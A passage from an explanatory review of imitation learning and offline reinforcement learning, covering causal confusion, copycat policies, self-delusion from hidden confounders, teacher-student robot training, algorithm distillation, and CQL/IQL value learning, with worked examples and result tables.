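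### More information, worse control

De Haan and colleagues used five tasks: a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, a one-legged hopping robot and three Atari games. In one version of each task, the policy's input included the demonstrator's previous action, either as an extra number or as a digit printed on the game screen. In the other version, the extra number was random noise or the screen had no digit.

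Policies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly whether or not they could see the previous action. Those that couldn't see it approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that could see it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that could see the previous action predicted the demonstrator better but played worse.

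The researchers had planted the misleading input themselves, so they also cited earlier results from another group. That group had trained two controllers to imitate driving in a realistic video game and gave only one of them the car's recent positions.

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
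| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Park and Levine's simulated robot arms showed the same pattern when they received a history, though other explanations remain open there.

### A policy for every possible set of causes

In their remedy, De Haan and colleagues put off deciding which inputs matter. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, because each input either influences the demonstrator or does not. The researchers trained one network to provide a separate policy for each set. At each training step they drew a set at random, replaced the inputs outside it with zeros, and trained the network to predict the demonstrator's action from the remaining inputs and a list of the hidden ones. For a car with two inputs, the light and the pedestrian, this gives four policies: one that uses both inputs, one that uses only the light, one that uses only the pedestrian,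 and one that uses neither.

The next stage chooses among these policies, and the researchers tried two ways of doing it. In the first, the algorithm collects states by letting the policies act, picks out those where they disagree most, and asks the demonstrator what to do in them. A pedestrian in the road with the light off is such a state, and the driver's answer counts against the policy that relies on the light. In the second, a policy runs for a whole episode, and the algorithm records only the total reward. The policy that relies on the light runs someone over and gets a low total. Either way, the choice comes after the cloning and doesn't change what the network learned from the demonstrations.

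The number of possible sets grows too quickly to test them all. The researchers described each Pong screen with 30 numbers, which allow about a billion sets. The algorithm therefore uses the results so far to estimate how much each input helps or hurts, and tries promising sets more often.

Choosing by reward and asking the demonstrator both identified the true causes in the valley and hopping tasks. Choosing by reward took tens of episodes and performed nearly as well as clones that had never seen the previous action. Asking the demonstrator closed only part of the gap, but it outperformed DAgger with far fewer questions. DAgger needed hundreds of labels in the valley task and tens of thousands in the hopping task to earn similar rewards.

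On the Atari games, choosing by reward improved all three clones, but asking the demonstrator didn't work. De Haan and colleagues think asking failed because agreement with the demonstrator is an imperfect substitute for reward. For example, a policy could agree with the demonstrator in nearly every frame and still miss the ball.

They also tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which the learner practises and a second network is trained to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. The learner's score depends on how closely its behaviour matches the demonstrator's, so it needs no task reward or further answers from the demonstrator. In the hopping task, GAIL matched the search by reward, but only after about 1,500 episodes. It never did better than chance on the Atari games.

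This kind of search can succeed only if the controller's inputs include the true causes. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) note in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* that interactive methods such as DAgger can help with facts that only the demonstrator could see.

### Repeating the previous action

A policy with even a short memory can often infer the previous action without a digit on the screen showing it. For example, two successive camera frames may reveal whether a car was braking. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who waits at a red light and moves off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action predicts every step correctly except the one where the driver sets off, but if it controlled the car,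 it would never move off.

Wen and colleagues trained clones to imitate demonstrators on six simulated robots. The clones received joint positions from the current and previous steps, but not speeds. To check whether the clones were copying their own past actions, the researchers measured how accurately a robot's last nine actions predicted its next one. In all six tasks, the prediction error was smaller for the clones than for their demonstrators, by a factor of roughly 3 to 38. The more predictable clones also tended to earn a smaller share of the demonstrator's reward. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed straight, and some clones controlling the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, never started to move.

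The researchers' remedy needs only the recordings. A second network learns to predict the previous action from the policy's internal encoding, and training changes the encoding to make this prediction harder. The second network also receives the next action, so training removes only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't share. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs to predict the next one, because the two are often nearly the same.

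| Average reward | Clone with two observations | Clone with the remedy | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Half-cheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| Reacher | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |

On the sixth robot, a humanoid, every clone did badly. Even DAgger with 500,000 queries earned 812, against the demonstrator's 4,963.

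In the hopping task, one version of the remedy increased the squared error in predicting the demonstrator's next action about tenfold, but more than doubled the reward. The remedy helped much less when policies took images as input.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar fault in cars driven by cloned controllers, called the inertia problem. If a driver waits 30 seconds at a light and the car records ten frames a second, the car is stationary in 300 frames, and the driver accelerates only in the last one. A cloned controller that receives the car's speed can learn that a stationary car stays stationary. It then stops too often and has trouble setting off again.

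The clone needs to know its speed to decide when to brake, so hiding the speed isn't a good solution. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the network both to drive and to estimate speed from the camera image, which encourages it to use visual cues such as traffic lights and free road. Extra inputs may cause problems besides confusion about causes. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that each added variable spreads the same recordings over more combinations of values, so the car is more likely to meet a combination that the data barely cover.

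### Newer remedies and larger robot models

People tend to look at what they are responding to, so their gaze is a clue to what caused their actions. In *GABRIL* (2025), Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues tracked the eyes of people playing 15 Atari games and trained clones to focus their visual processing on the places where the player had looked. The clones needed gaze data only during training.

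When the researchers printed the previous action on the screen, ordinary clones scored lower in all 15 games. In Qbert, the score fell from 8,646 to 3,597. Gaze training raised it to 5,840 and improved scores by an average of 27 per cent across the games, but it reached the score of an ordinary clone that had never seen the printed action in only 4 of the 15. In simulated driving, gaze training improved the driving score by 8.2 per cent on routes from the training data and 8.5 per cent on new ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues did not design the method to stop clones from copying past actions.

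Demonstrators can also explain their actions directly. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), demonstrators attach markers to the objects that matter and say what they are doing. Without this help, a robot that always saw a bowl beside the coffee cup may learn to reach for the spot next to the bowl, and fail when someone takes the bowl away.

In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of failure on a simulated two-armed robot. The robot had to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six other cubes lay in fixed positions throughout the demonstrations. The clone completed 89 per cent of transfers with those cubes present and 23 per cent after the researchers removed them.

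Causal-ACT adapts de Haan and colleagues' search and chooses the set of inputs by reward. It completed 82 per cent of transfers without the extra cubes. With a randomly chosen set of inputs, it completed 48 per cent, which suggests that part of the gain comes from training with hidden inputs and the rest from choosing by reward. The search probably did not find the exact causes, because the network described each image with 153,600 numbers and the search could try only a tiny fraction of the possible sets.

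A simpler remedy, which worked even better, was to vary the number, positions and colours of the extra cubes in the demonstrations. With between one and six extra cubes in the demonstrations, an ordinary clone completed 91 per cent of transfers when no extra cubes were present. This took more demonstrations, and the researchers had to know what to vary. When the demonstrations always contained six extra cubes and only their positions and colours changed, the success rate was 34 per cent.

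Large robot models have a similar problem. In *CofactVLA*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the cloned model π0.5 on a real arm after training it on about 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks. It succeeded in 71.0 per cent of trials in familiar scenes and 23.5 per cent in changed ones. On one task, moving a tennis ball from one plate to another, its success rate fell from 100 per cent to 0.

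Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model responding to the scene and ignoring the written instruction. Their remedy computes each movement with and without the instruction, then strengthens the part of the instructed movement that points in a different direction from the uninstructed one. It also weakens the visual features that dominate when there is no instruction. With both changes, success rose to 90.8 per cent in familiar scenes and 75.8 per cent in changed ones, without any reward or practice.

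The improvement is large, but it doesn't establish that causal confusion was the whole problem. Zhang and colleagues did not isolate a cue that the model had mistaken for a cause. One changed scene had a chequered background, and a model might fail there just because it had never seen one.

### Reward training can make the same mistake

A reward-trained car that braked only when the dashboard light was on would soon crash in training, and the low return would lead it to learn a different rule. This protection depends on the reward being right. Engineers sometimes train a network to supply the reward, using people's judgements about which of two runs is better, and that network can also learn to rely on the wrong feature.

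Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in three simulated robot tasks. They generated 52,326 comparisons from a known reward, so the judgements contained no human error. They fitted a second reward r to the comparisons by assuming that run B beats run A with probability

e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the two runs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

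| Task | New comparisons that the learned reward ranked correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The feeding robot moved its spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. A reward of −|d| is highest at the mouth. Most of the runs approached from the front, where d is positive and −d equals −|d|, so a reward of −d ranks them just as well. But 20 centimetres behind the mouth, −d is +20, which is higher than the 0 at the mouth, so a robot maximising −d would move the spoon past the mouth.

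Reinforcement learning then over-optimised the learned reward. On the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 by that reward but −27 by the true reward. The policy trained on the true reward scored 124 by the learned reward and 129 by the true one. The learned reward was accurate on the kinds of run that the comparisons covered, but optimising it led the robot away from them. This resembles a clone that predicts recorded actions well but fails when it acts.

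Further training with data from the policy's own runs did not reliably solve the problem. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled runs from the latest policy, added comparisons that included those runs, and trained both the reward and the policy further. After 50 rounds, the learned reward still ranked test comparisons accurately, but the policy still performed poorly.

A correct reward doesn't guarantee success either. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right end during training. Reward-trained policies could learn to run right instead of seeking the coin, because both earned the same reward. For physical control, Banayeeanzade and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on removing such confusion from reward-trained motion planning for mobile robots.

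### What practice can correct

Practice can correct a false link if the learner's own actions can break it. The dashboard light depends on the pedal, so letting the clone drive exposes the mistake, whether the correction comes from a demonstrator or from reward. But the policy's actions don't move the coin or the six extra cubes, so a reward-trained robot that always practised among the cubes could probably come to rely on them too. To break these links, someone has to move the objects during training.

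Starting the system in different states can also break a false link between an input and the demonstrator's action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses this to find and hide misleading inputs without asking the demonstrator or observing reward. In simulated pole-balancing and reaching tasks, its clones performed nearly as well as clones whose misleading inputs the researchers had removed by hand.

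Remedies that use only recordings show that practice isn't always necessary, but they tend to rely on what people already know. Wen and colleagues knew that the previous action was the likely source of the error, and Codevilla and colleagues suspected speed. Gaze and markers convey the demonstrator's knowledge of what matters. De Haan and colleagues' search needed no such hint because it tested the candidate causes in action.

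The evidence therefore suggests that interaction matters more than reward for correcting mistakes like the one about the dashboard light. Still, in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, using reward to choose among policies led to better choices than using the demonstrator's answers, and reward can be used when no demonstrator is available.

Their search also raises a difficulty for Butlin's view. A policy that the search chose by total episode reward seems to meet his definition of an agent, while one that it chose by asking the demonstrator does not. Both methods start from the same cloned network, and both identified the true causes in the valley and hopping tasks, so the two controllers could be identical. Butlin accepts that identical controllers can differ in agency, but here the reward would have contributed only the choice of which inputs to hide.

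## Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

The clone that braked for the dashboard light could also see the pedestrian, so its observations included the true cause of the driver's action. But sometimes the demonstrator acts on a fact that the clone never observes. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) describe drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice, even where they can't see the ice. In recordings of their driving, high speeds are associated with dry roads. A clone with a memory can learn this association and later treat its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice.

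Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* and explain it with a game simple enough to calculate in full.

### Two boxes

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The recordings show which box the demonstrator opened and what was inside, but not how the demonstrator knew. Here θ is the prize's location, a is the opened box and o is its contents.

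A clone learns to predict both the actions and the results in these recordings. The demonstrator opened each box half the time, so the clone picks one at random, which is reasonable given what it has observed. But whichever box the demonstrator opened, the recording ends with a prize, so after opening either box the clone wrongly predicts a prize with probability 1, when the true probability is 1/2.

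The clone's calculation is correct for someone watching the demonstrator. By Bayes' rule,

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1,

because the demonstrator opens box 1 with probability 1 if the prize is there and with probability 0 if it isn't. The location is a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the demonstrator's action and what follows it. But the location had no influence on the clone's random pick, so the pick is no evidence about the location. Statisticians write do(a) for an action that someone sets independently of the hidden factor, and call it an intervention. Here P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) is still ½, and so is the probability of a prize.

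The same distinction applies after the controller has observed a result. There are two ways to calculate the probability of θ:

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means that the products must be rescaled to add up to 1 over all values of θ. The two formulas differ only by the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the demonstrator would choose a if the hidden fact were θ. A controller that leaves this factor out learns from the results of its actions but not from the actions themselves. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, it concludes that the prize is in box 2. Conditioning gives 0/0 here because no recording contains a frog.

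### Learning nothing from failure

A clone that makes a series of choices can act on its false conclusions. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit problem with five options, called arms. One arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the other four with probability 0.25. The demonstrator knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The clone doesn't know, so on each turn it calculates the probability that each arm is best and chooses as the demonstrator would, given those probabilities.

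At the start, every arm has a 20 per cent chance of being the best. The formulas give these chances for an arm after the controller has pulled it once:

| Result of the first pull | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Pays out | 82% | 43% |
| Pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

Under conditioning, an arm looks better after it fails to give a reward. The failure is three times as likely if the arm is a poor one, but the demonstrator is six times as likely to pull the arm if it is the best. Together, these make the arm twice as likely to be the best as each of the others. After three failures in a row, the arm has a 67 per cent chance of being the best under conditioning, and less than 1 per cent under intervention.

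Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for 20 turns. In one conditioning run, the controller pulled the same poor arm on 19 turns and received five payouts. In another, it pulled a different poor arm on 14 turns. In the third, it tried the best arm early and stayed with it. The intervening controller tried several arms in every run and pulled the best one on eight or nine of the last ten turns.

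There were only three runs, and in all of them the researchers calculated the probabilities directly instead of training a clone. To check whether a trained network makes the same error, Vuorio and colleagues trained one with a memory on unlimited demonstrations of this bandit. Its choices closely matched those of the conditioning formula, and when it chose the arms itself, it did much worse than the demonstrator.

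### Asking the demonstrator afterwards

Ortega and colleagues propose a form of training that removes the error.

1. The demonstrator knows the hidden fact, and the learner does not.
2. The learner predicts what the demonstrator would do, as a set of probabilities, and draws its own action from them.
3. The learner's action takes effect, and the learner stores the action and its result in memory.
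4. The demonstrator says what it would have done. The training penalty is the one used in cloning, applied to that answer.

The demonstrator's answer is used only to compute the penalty, so the learner never has it in memory when predicting the next action. The learner's own actions in these histories carry no information about the hidden fact, so it can predict the demonstrator well only by using the results. Ortega and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible learner learns the intervening formula. Engineers can then freeze its parameters, and it will still adapt to each new bandit through its memory.

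DAgger collects similar answers but uses them to correct the clone's mistakes in unfamiliar states, so it becomes less useful as the clone gets better at copying. Self-delusion remains even if the clone predicts the recordings perfectly, so a larger network or more recordings will not remove it.

Recordings alone can't replace the demonstrator's answers in general. Suppose a recording shows the demonstrator opening box 1 and finding the prize, but the learner picks box 2. The recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A trainer could switch to a recording in which the demonstrator opened box 2, but the prize was in box 2 that time, so the learner would again find a prize wherever it looked.

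Ortega and colleagues concluded that learning from recordings alone requires assumptions about the hidden fact. Vuorio and colleagues found assumptions that are sufficient in theory. The hidden fact must stay the same throughout each recording, there must be infinitely many recordings of infinite length, and the demonstrator must try every action in every state infinitely often. Each recording then shows how one version of the world responds to every action and what the demonstrator does in it. A new controller can compare the results of its own actions with these versions and copy what the demonstrator does in those that fit best. The bandit's demonstrator meets the last condition because it pulls each arm some of the time, but the demonstrator with the two boxes doesn't, because it never opens the wrong one.

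### When the error is large

Self-delusion disappears if the controller can observe everything the demonstrator acted on. With glass boxes, for example, the controller would see the prize before choosing, so its choice could not change its estimate of where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to be negligible in many practical settings because the observations are informative enough.

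Where something does remain hidden, the size of the error depends on whether the demonstrator's choices or the world's responses provide more evidence about it. Vuorio and colleagues found that the error is large when the demonstrator is nearly deterministic and the world is noisy, so a consistent demonstrator makes the error worse even though it is easier to copy. If the bandit's demonstrator pulled the best arm with probability 0.3 and each of the others with probability 0.175, a pull would count as weaker evidence than a failure, and an arm would look worse after failing, as it should.

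They also trained clones on three simulated control tasks. In one, a spacecraft had to land, but the controls for its left and right engines were swapped in some episodes. In the others, a two-legged robot had to run at a target speed and a four-legged one had to reach a goal. The demonstrators knew whether the engine controls were swapped, the target speed or the position of the goal, while the clones had a memory and at most noisy hints. Even with unlimited demonstrations, the clones did much worse than clones that received the hidden information. DAgger quickly closed most of the gap on all three tasks.

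The researchers deliberately made these tasks noisy, so the results show that self-delusion can ruin a controller but not how often it does.

Vuorio and colleagues also developed a remedy for cases where the demonstrator is no longer available. The learner first practises, and a network learns to estimate the hidden fact from how the world responds to the learner's actions. Because the learner doesn't know the hidden fact, its actions can't reveal it. The network then estimates the hidden fact in each recorded demonstration, and the policy learns to copy the demonstrator's action given that estimate. In use, the controller repeatedly updates its estimate and acts on it.

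This method matched DAgger on two of the three tasks and came close on the third, with no reward and no queries to the demonstrator. The spacecraft task is a version of the miswired house, so a controller can learn to pass an adaptation test by imitation and practice. The method assumes that the hidden fact stays the same throughout an episode, but a real road may be icy only in places.

### Robots that feel the load

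According to *APEX* (2026), which describes a humanoid robot that climbs onto high platforms, legged robots are widely trained by the teacher-student method, in which a controller learns to copy a teacher that has more information. The teacher is a policy trained in simulation, where the software can supply exact values for things like friction and load. The student receives only what the real robot's sensors can measure.

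An influential early version is rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed for a 12-kilogram four-legged robot. They first trained a walking policy in simulation, rewarding it for moving forward at up to 0.35 metres per second and penalising wasted effort, hard impacts and slipping feet. The policy received the robot's joint positions and other measurements, along with eight numbers that summarised the friction, load, motor strength and ground height.

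The real robot can't measure these conditions directly, so the researchers trained a second network, the adaptation module, to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of movement. If a leg moves less than expected for a given command, for example, the robot may be carrying a load. This second stage used ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator supplied the correct numbers.

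During this stage, the robot walked using the module's own estimates, which were very poor at first. Kumar and colleagues did this, as in DAgger, so that the module would learn from stumbles as well as good walking. Training this way should also protect against self-delusion. A policy with accurate information about friction will probably step differently on slippery ground, so a module trained on that policy's runs could learn to infer friction from the steps instead of the slips. On the real robot, the steps would depend on the module's own estimate, so a wrong estimate could produce steps that the module then takes as evidence for it.

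The researchers compared several controllers in simulation, changing the conditions at random while the robot walked.

| Controller | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Receives the true conditions | 76.2% |
| Estimates the conditions with the adaptation module | 73.5% |
| Single policy trained to cope with all conditions | 62.4% |
| Same walking policy with the adaptation module off | 52.1% |

The controller then ran on the real robot without further training. The robot carried up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate, although the loads in training had not exceeded 6 kilograms. With the module off, it rarely fell but could not move forward with more than 8 kilograms. With the module on, it also crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic-wrapped feet in 90 per cent of runs. In one of these runs, the module's estimate changed when the robot began to slip and did not change back after the robot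 recovered its rhythm.

Recent systems often train the student directly on the teacher's actions. In *GuideWalk* (2026), a humanoid student walks over simulated terrain, and at every state the student reaches, a frozen teacher with extra information supplies the action the teacher would have taken. This is close to the procedure Ortega and colleagues recommend. Training also uses rewards to fit a separate network that estimates returns, but the student's policy learns from the teacher's actions.

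*S2M-Trek* (2026) measured the effect of training a student on its own trajectories, using a wheeled, legged robot that carried balls. A student trained only by cloning carried five balls without dropping any in 4 per cent of trials. One round of training on its own trajectories raised this to 72 per cent, and the final version reached 85 per cent. On a stricter measure, the three results were 0, 14 and 17 per cent. Training on the student's own trajectories reduces both compounding error and self-delusion, so these figures can't separate the two effects.

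Kumar and colleagues' robot passes the adaptation test for load and friction while its parameters stay fixed. Like the heat pump controller that estimates b, it does this by comparing the commands it sent with what happened. The result covers only the kinds of change that the simulator produced, so it gives no reason to expect the robot could walk with two of its motors swapped.

The alternative is to retrain the policy. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes a legged robot whose original policy, trained in simulation under varied conditions, failed every trial with an added 15-kilogram load and every trial on an oiled surface. For each task, the researchers collected about 30 minutes of data from the real robot, used it to correct a learned model of the robot's movements, and trained the policy further inside that model. The robot then succeeded in four of five trials with the load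 and all five on oil. Here the adaptation came from the controller and its training process together, whereas Kumar and colleagues' controller adapts by itself in under a second.

A frozen policy that adapts like this fits Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent much better than a thermostat does. But the robot learned to detect a load through supervised learning and to walk with one through reward training, so it doesn't show that adaptation can arise without reward.

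### Copying someone who experiments

A recording is safer to learn from if the demonstrator knew no more than the clone does. If the demonstrator's choices depend only on a history that the clone also observes, then given that history, P(a | θ) is the same for every θ. The factor therefore cancels from the posterior over θ, and conditioning on the action gives the same answer as intervening on it.

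In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) used demonstrators of this kind. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with new, randomly drawn causal links between them. The demonstrator first set each variable in turn and observed the effect on the others. It was then told to make one variable as large as possible, and it chose the best action based on its experiments. The clone learned to predict these actions from recordings alone.

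In every training episode, D had no influence on E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the clone in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. The clone experimented, found the new link and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices were much closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. In a version with ten variables, the clone received a list of the five that mattered. It learned to experiment on only those, even for combinations it had never encountered.

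Explanations can also help when recordings are ambiguous. In another task, the rewarded object differed from the others in shape, colour and texture at once, so the recordings didn't show which difference mattered. Clones that also learned to predict written explanations about shape chose by shape when the researchers separated the three features.

Lampinen and colleagues say their results complement those of Ortega and colleagues rather than refute them. They used systems with few variables, an unlimited supply of recordings and demonstrators that experimented thoroughly, and they still expect controllers that practise to be more robust. But the results show that a controller can learn how to find things out without interacting with anything during training.

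Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, extended the idea by cloning the process of learning from reward. They trained a separate reinforcement learner on each of many tasks and saved its history, from its first attempts to mastery. A sequence model then learned to predict each action from the observations, actions and rewards before it. Because the learners improved over time, predicting their next actions accurately meant predicting slightly better behaviour than the preceding history contained.

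In one task, the controller had to find an invisible goal in a dark room of 9 by 9 squares, given only its position and whether it had received a reward. With its parameters fixed, the cloned model searched new rooms, found the goal and returned to it in later attempts. In a harder version, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible arrangements appeared in training, but the model became nearly optimal on mostly new ones. It needed a memory covering two to four attempts to learn this well.

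When Laskin and colleagues trained the same kind of model only on expert behaviour, it failed to explore in most of the tasks. They attribute this to the lack of any learning in the expert data, but self-delusion may also contribute. An expert's first steps, unlike a beginner's, show where the goal is. A clone of the expert could therefore step left and treat that step as evidence that the goal is on the left.

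Algorithm distillation, as this method is called, is hard to fit with Butlin's view. The model's training is supervised, with a correct action for every history, so the model doesn't meet his definition of an agent. Yet once trained, it seeks reward in unfamiliar rooms and gets better at finding it. Butlin could count the changes in its memory as a second learning process, which does respond to the effects of the model's actions. But then a system could become an agent by copying a learner.

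The evidence for robots is more modest. In *VLRLA*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) added a memory of past attempts and their rewards to the cloned robot model π0.5, and trained this addition on records of reinforcement learning in simulation. Average success rose from 48.6 to 66.2 per cent on six simulated tasks from the training data and from 53.3 to 60.6 per cent on six new ones. A version of π0.5 trained directly with reinforcement learning, without such a memory, reached 60.8 per cent on the new tasks. A distilled model's ability to cope when conditions change partway through probably depends on its training records. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) suggests that a model may learn to adapt to changes in the task or the reward if those records contain such changes.

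### Whether the cure needs reward

Correcting self-delusion does not require reward. In the procedure that Ortega and colleagues recommend, the learner receives a demonstrator's answers, and in Vuorio and colleagues' method it only observes how the world responds. Many of the demonstrators in these experiments had learned from reward, but the correction would work equally well with a person who knew where the prize was.

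A controller can correct the error by training on records of its own failures. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated padlock that had 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct setting of the other five changed each time. The demonstrators always knew the full code, so a model trained on their games learned to predict that the lock would open after its own guesses at the last five switches. The researchers then had the model play, marked the games in which it didn't find the code as failures, and trained it further on these records. The gap between its predictions and the true chance of success, measured by KL divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

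Reward isn't sufficient either. Shao's thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2025), describes an airline that wants to learn from old sales records which ticket prices bring in the most revenue. Holidays increase both prices and sales, so a learner that doesn't know about holidays may conclude that high prices cause high sales. Its objective is correct, but the people who set the prices knew something that the records leave out. Asking a sequence model for a high return can mislead it in a similar way.

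Records like these can still be useful if they include something that affected the result only by changing the action. Fuel costs, for example, affect ticket prices but not how many people want to fly, so sales after a rise in fuel costs show the effect of price alone. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) applies this idea to imitation, again without reward.

A reinforcement learner that practices usually avoids self-delusion, mainly because its own actions produce the data. Like a learner trained with DAgger, it chooses those actions without the hidden knowledge and then observes their results.

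However, a controller can learn to predict the results of its actions more accurately without choosing better actions. After the further training, the padlock model had largely stopped predicting success for wrong guesses, but the share of games in which it opened the lock rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. To improve its choices, a controller also needs a way to rank them, such as a demonstrator's answers, a goal or a reward.

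## Reward without interaction: offline reinforcement learning and decision transformers

In offline reinforcement learning, a learner uses the rewards recorded in a fixed log to rank actions it has never taken itself. Behaviour cloning can use the same log and ignore the rewards, so comparing the two methods shows what reward adds when neither learner interacts with the world.

### Learning values from a log

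Each entry in the log consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. From these entries, many offline methods learn action values as DQN does, moving each estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in the next state.

Taking the maximum causes errors because the log may contain only one or two of those actions. Suppose a robot arm can push a door in five ways, each truly worth 5. The log contains many examples of the first way, and the network correctly values it at 5. For the other four, which nobody tried, the network's estimates are 3, 4, 6 and 7. These are right on average, but the maximum is 7. Training then uses 7 to value the movement that brought the arm to the door, so the error spreads to earlier steps. A learner that practised would try the push it had rated at 7, receive about 5 and correct the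 estimate. An offline learner can't make this correction because it can't try the push.

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) sorts the remedies into two groups. Policy-constraint methods keep the controller close to the behaviour in the log, for example by ruling out actions that appear too rarely in it. Conservative methods subtract a penalty from an action's value, and the penalty shrinks as examples of the action accumulate. Suppose the penalty is 4/√n for an action with n examples, and an untried action counts as having one. If the log contains 100 examples of the first push, its value falls from 5 to 4.6, while the highest guess for an untried push falls from 7 to 3. The controller then chooses the first push. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a common method of this kind.

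Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never needs a value for an untried action. As Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, it estimates a value V(s) near the upper end of what the recorded actions achieved in each state, and uses V(s′) in place of the maximum. It then clones the log, giving each action the weight

e^(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))).

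With β = 1, an action with an estimated value 2 above V(s) gets a weight of 7.4, and one with an estimated value 2 below gets 0.14. IQL therefore averages over actions another agent took, as cloning does, but weights each action by its estimated results, much as a policy gradient does.

### Joining recorded paths

Learning values can produce a route that nobody took. Suppose a log contains three runs on a small map, and later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

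| Recorded run | Total reward |
|---|---|
| A to B to D | 0 |
| B to C | 10 |
| A to E | 2 |

No run goes from A to C. But the second run gives the move from B to C a value of 10, so the best result available from B is 10. The move from A to B earns nothing, so its value is 0 + 10 = 10, which is more than the 2 for going to E. A controller that starts at A will therefore go to B and then to C. Researchers call combining runs in this way stitching.

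A policy cloned from the same log would choose randomly between B and E at A, and between C and D at B, so it would reach C a quarter of the time. Cloning only the best run wouldn't help, because that run starts at B and contains no example of what to do at A.

The stitched route is an untested prediction. It relies on the description of B including everything that affects the trip to C. If robots coming from A reach B with nearly empty batteries, and the log doesn't record battery charge, they may never get to C.

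### When reward beats cloning on the same data

Kumar and colleagues proved that with expert demonstrations and no further assumptions about the task, no offline method has a meaningfully better worst case than behavioral cloning. Every method has to guess in states missing from the log, and rewards recorded in other states don't help.

Reward can help even with expert data if the robot will start from different places than the demonstrator did, or if precision matters only at a few moments. A robot crossing a wide hall can take many routes, but it has to line up carefully with a narrow door. With rewards, it can learn that most directions in the hall are good enough, whereas a clone has to learn the demonstrator's exact choice everywhere. Reward doesn't have this advantage when the robot is walking along a cliff edge, because any wrong step there is fatal.

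Long tasks also favour learning from reward over cloning, provided the log includes mistakes and still covers the states that a good policy visits. For tasks with a limited total reward, Kumar and colleagues' bound on cloning's shortfall grows in proportion to the task's length, while their bound for conservative learning from such a log grows with its square root. Foster and colleagues later found conditions under which cloning's shortfall doesn't grow with length, so experiments are better evidence than a comparison of bounds.

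Kumar and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robot-arm tasks, using equal amounts of data. The noisy logs came from a scripted demonstrator that sometimes failed.

| Task | Cloning, expert log | CQL, expert log | CQL, noisy log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
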